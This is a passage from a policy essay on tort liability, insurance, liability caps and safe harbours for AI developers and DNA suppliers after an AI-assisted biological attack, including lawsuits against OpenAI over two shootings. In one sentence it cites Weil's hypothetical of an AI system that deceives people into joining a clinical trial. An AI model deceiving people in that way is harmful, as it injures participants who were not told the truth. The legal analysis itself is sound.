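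Knowledge favours lawsuits more than the other factors in Shavell's model do, because a regulator has to set one standard for everybody, while each firm knows its own circumstances and can adjust. For biological weapons, though, the government knows things that firms don't. Administrative costs also seem to favour lawsuits, because courts have no work to do until someone suffers harm, but after a pandemic courts could face millions of claims and might not be functioning.

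Shavell's 1984 paper concludes that government should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment, and pandemic-scale harm fits this description well. In the model, it is still best to combine rules with lawsuits when lawsuits provide a fair part of the right incentive, because the threat of a suit leads riskier firms to do more than the legal minimum. The threat adds nothing if a firm has very few assets. By this reasoning, small DNA suppliers need rules, and the largest AI developers should face both rules and lawsuits.

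Shavell also suggests a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm may be able to afford this tax even if it could never pay for the harm. For the small supplier in the earlier examples, the tax would be $10 million a year, five times its sales, so the firm would have to reduce the risk or close. But the tax office would need to know how likely the firm was to supply an attacker.

### Weil's case for punishing near-misses

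Law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the law can be changed to cover harms too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes strict liability for AI developers, and punitive damages (payments beyond the harm itself) in cases that could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into joining. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives another $20 million, an equal share of that loss. The developer pays for the risk of catastrophe after a small accident, while it still has money and the courts still function.

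Shavell generally opposes punitive damages because they can make firms too cautious, but he makes an exception when wrongdoers sometimes escape liability. If only one in four is held liable, he would multiply the damages by four. Weil's proposal follows similar logic, except that the wrongdoer escapes full liability because the damages would be too large to pay.

Weil prefers strict liability partly because it spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. He also expects it to make companies look for new safety methods, whereas negligence requires only established ones. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law already makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

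In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability could hinder innovation, that courts adapt slowly, and that reckless developers might ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil replies that legislators could settle the rules in advance and require insurance. He thinks strict liability would discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits.

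Current law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and American courts rarely uphold awards of more than about nine times the actual harm, while Weil's example needs 200 times. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If that estimate were as uncertain as Righetti's baseline forecast for a lone attacker, which ran from 0.02% to 1.4%, the right award could be anywhere between $200 million and $14 billion. Weil fairly replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less information.

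Weil's proposal fits accidents better than attacks. If a would-be attacker's experiment fails, or the police arrest him in time, nobody is hurt, so nobody can sue. Weil concedes that the method works badly if small, compensable disasters are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. With a contagious pathogen, the first attack that injures anyone might be the catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can be "actively perverse". Society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, but a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Testing by the government or independent experts would avoid this, because the developer could no longer protect itself by not looking. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for suits, but also wants regulation that applies before harm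 occurs.

### The lawsuits over two shootings

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no American law exempts software in general from tort suits. Section 230 is a narrower law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts are starting to consider whether a chatbot's developer is liable for a user's crime.

Families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that developers aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't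 protect OpenAI from liability (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). By 25 November 2026, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

OpenAI may find the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia harder to defend because it had already banned the suspect's account. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits in September over that attack. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. Even if the plaintiffs win on this point, the ruling may not help victims of a deliberate epidemic, because the therapist's duty usually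 depends on a threat to a particular person, and someone planning an epidemic may have no particular victim in mind.

The argument about factual information matters most for biology, where much of the help a model could give is accurate laboratory advice. If judges accept the argument, developers might rarely be liable for biological attacks. A DNA supplier could not use the same defence, because a tube of DNA is clearly a physical product. In the invented case, only the supplier would then be liable, and the victims would recover 10 units of 100.

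Legislators could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of the same year would protect developers that publish certain technical documents, but only when a professional such as a doctor uses the AI to serve a client, so it would not protect them in a case about an attacker.

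The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A company can't reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the harm, and companies liable for the same harm are jointly responsible. Victims still have to show that the product was defective. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, which would protect many university makers of biological tools.

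### Caps, pools and public funds

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled in advance who would pay for an American nuclear accident. Reactor operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits operators' liability to that total, and Congress would decide what to do about anything above it.

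The pool gives each operator a reason to care how well the others run their plants. A similar pool could help among DNA suppliers, because careful firms now have little influence over careless ones. But suppliers are small. If 200 of them each paid $5 million after an attack, they would raise $1 billion, or 1% of a $100 billion loss. Ten developers paying $10 billion each could cover the full loss.

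Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents in the US, as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that a cap makes the public bear the worst risks, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. He also argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. His objection is strong against a low cap but weaker against one close to everything the developer has, since a company can't pay more than that anyway.

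*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow class of catastrophic AI accidents. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim from only one party, so the others don't need to insure against the same event. For a deliberate attack, making only the developer liable would remove the supplier's remaining fear of a lawsuit, so its screening would depend entirely on regulation.

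*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with immunity in exchange for safety measures and with no-fault compensation, which pays victims without making them prove who was to blame. The usual American example of no-fault compensation is the fund for vaccine injuries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that about 85% of the fund's spending reaches victims, compared with roughly half of what defendants pay in tort cases.

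Congress created a compensation fund for victims eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and limited the airlines' liability to their insurance. The fund paid about $7 billion to people, most of whom had to give up their right to sue. This was quick and humane, but an AI company might expect the same rescue after a biological attack and so take less care. A 1% levy on the $1.6 billion American DNA market would raise $16 million a year, too little to build up a fund of this size in advance, so only the Treasury could finance one.

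### What insurers could enforce

Insurance could help divide duties before an attack if insurers charged careless firms more. Weil wants to require developers to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model.

A lower premium would give the small DNA supplier almost no incentive to screen. Suppose the law required it to carry $10 million of cover. With a one in 10,000 chance of a claim each year, the insurer's expected cost is $1,000 a year. If screening removed 90% of the risk, a fair discount would be $900, but screening costs $80,000. To make the supplier screen, the insurer would have to refuse cover to any supplier that didn't, and the law would have to close suppliers without cover, which would leave the insurer doing a regulator's job. Shavell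 also warns that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful if insurers can't observe what their customers do.

Insurers may not want to cover catastrophic AI misuse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI problems seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks separately. Since then Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI, starting in January 2026. Many policies also exclude communicable disease, a practice that spread after covid-19. A biological attack planned with a chatbot could fall under both exclusions. Ball writes that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and some municipalities unable to buy affordable insurance, or any at all.

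The federal government has shared insurers' terrorism losses since 2002, up to a programme-wide total of $100 billion a year. But insurers don't have to offer terrorism cover for biological weapons if their ordinary policies exclude biological harm, so the programme may be less help after the most expensive attacks than after others.

### Whether compliance should protect a firm

In the United States, a firm that followed the rules can normally still be found negligent, because a court can decide that a reasonable firm would have done more. In a 1932 case, tugboat owners lost a suit over barges that sank in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tugs had them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry legal weight. If most developers filter biology requests, a plaintiff can cite their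 filters as evidence against one that doesn't.

Ball's proposal would give developers more certainty about liability. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse. The SAFETY Act of 2002 is an American precedent. It limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products, usually to the amount of their insurance.

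The case for protection from liability is strongest for a supplier that checked an order properly against NIST's list and shipped a sequence that NIST had left out. The government chose the list, and suing the supplier would do little to improve it. Protection could also persuade firms to accept audits they would otherwise refuse.

The main drawback of this protection is that it gives firms less reason to do more than the standard requires. Shavell expects combining regulation with liability to give them that reason. A certified developer that discovered a new way around its own filters could wait until the next audit to fix it. The protection should therefore cover claims that the standard was too weak, but not claims that the firm failed to follow it or ignored a danger it knew about.

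Protecting a small supplier from liability costs victims very little, because it could not have paid them much anyway. In the invented case, victims would lose at most 10 units if the supplier were protected, but could lose 90 if the developer were. If Congress wants to protect developers, it could create a public fund to pay victims and charge developers for the protection. With a 1% yearly chance of attack, a fair price under joint and several liability would be 0.9 units a year. A lower price would subsidize AI development. Reducing the price as a developer's safeguards improved would restore some of the incentive that the protection removed.
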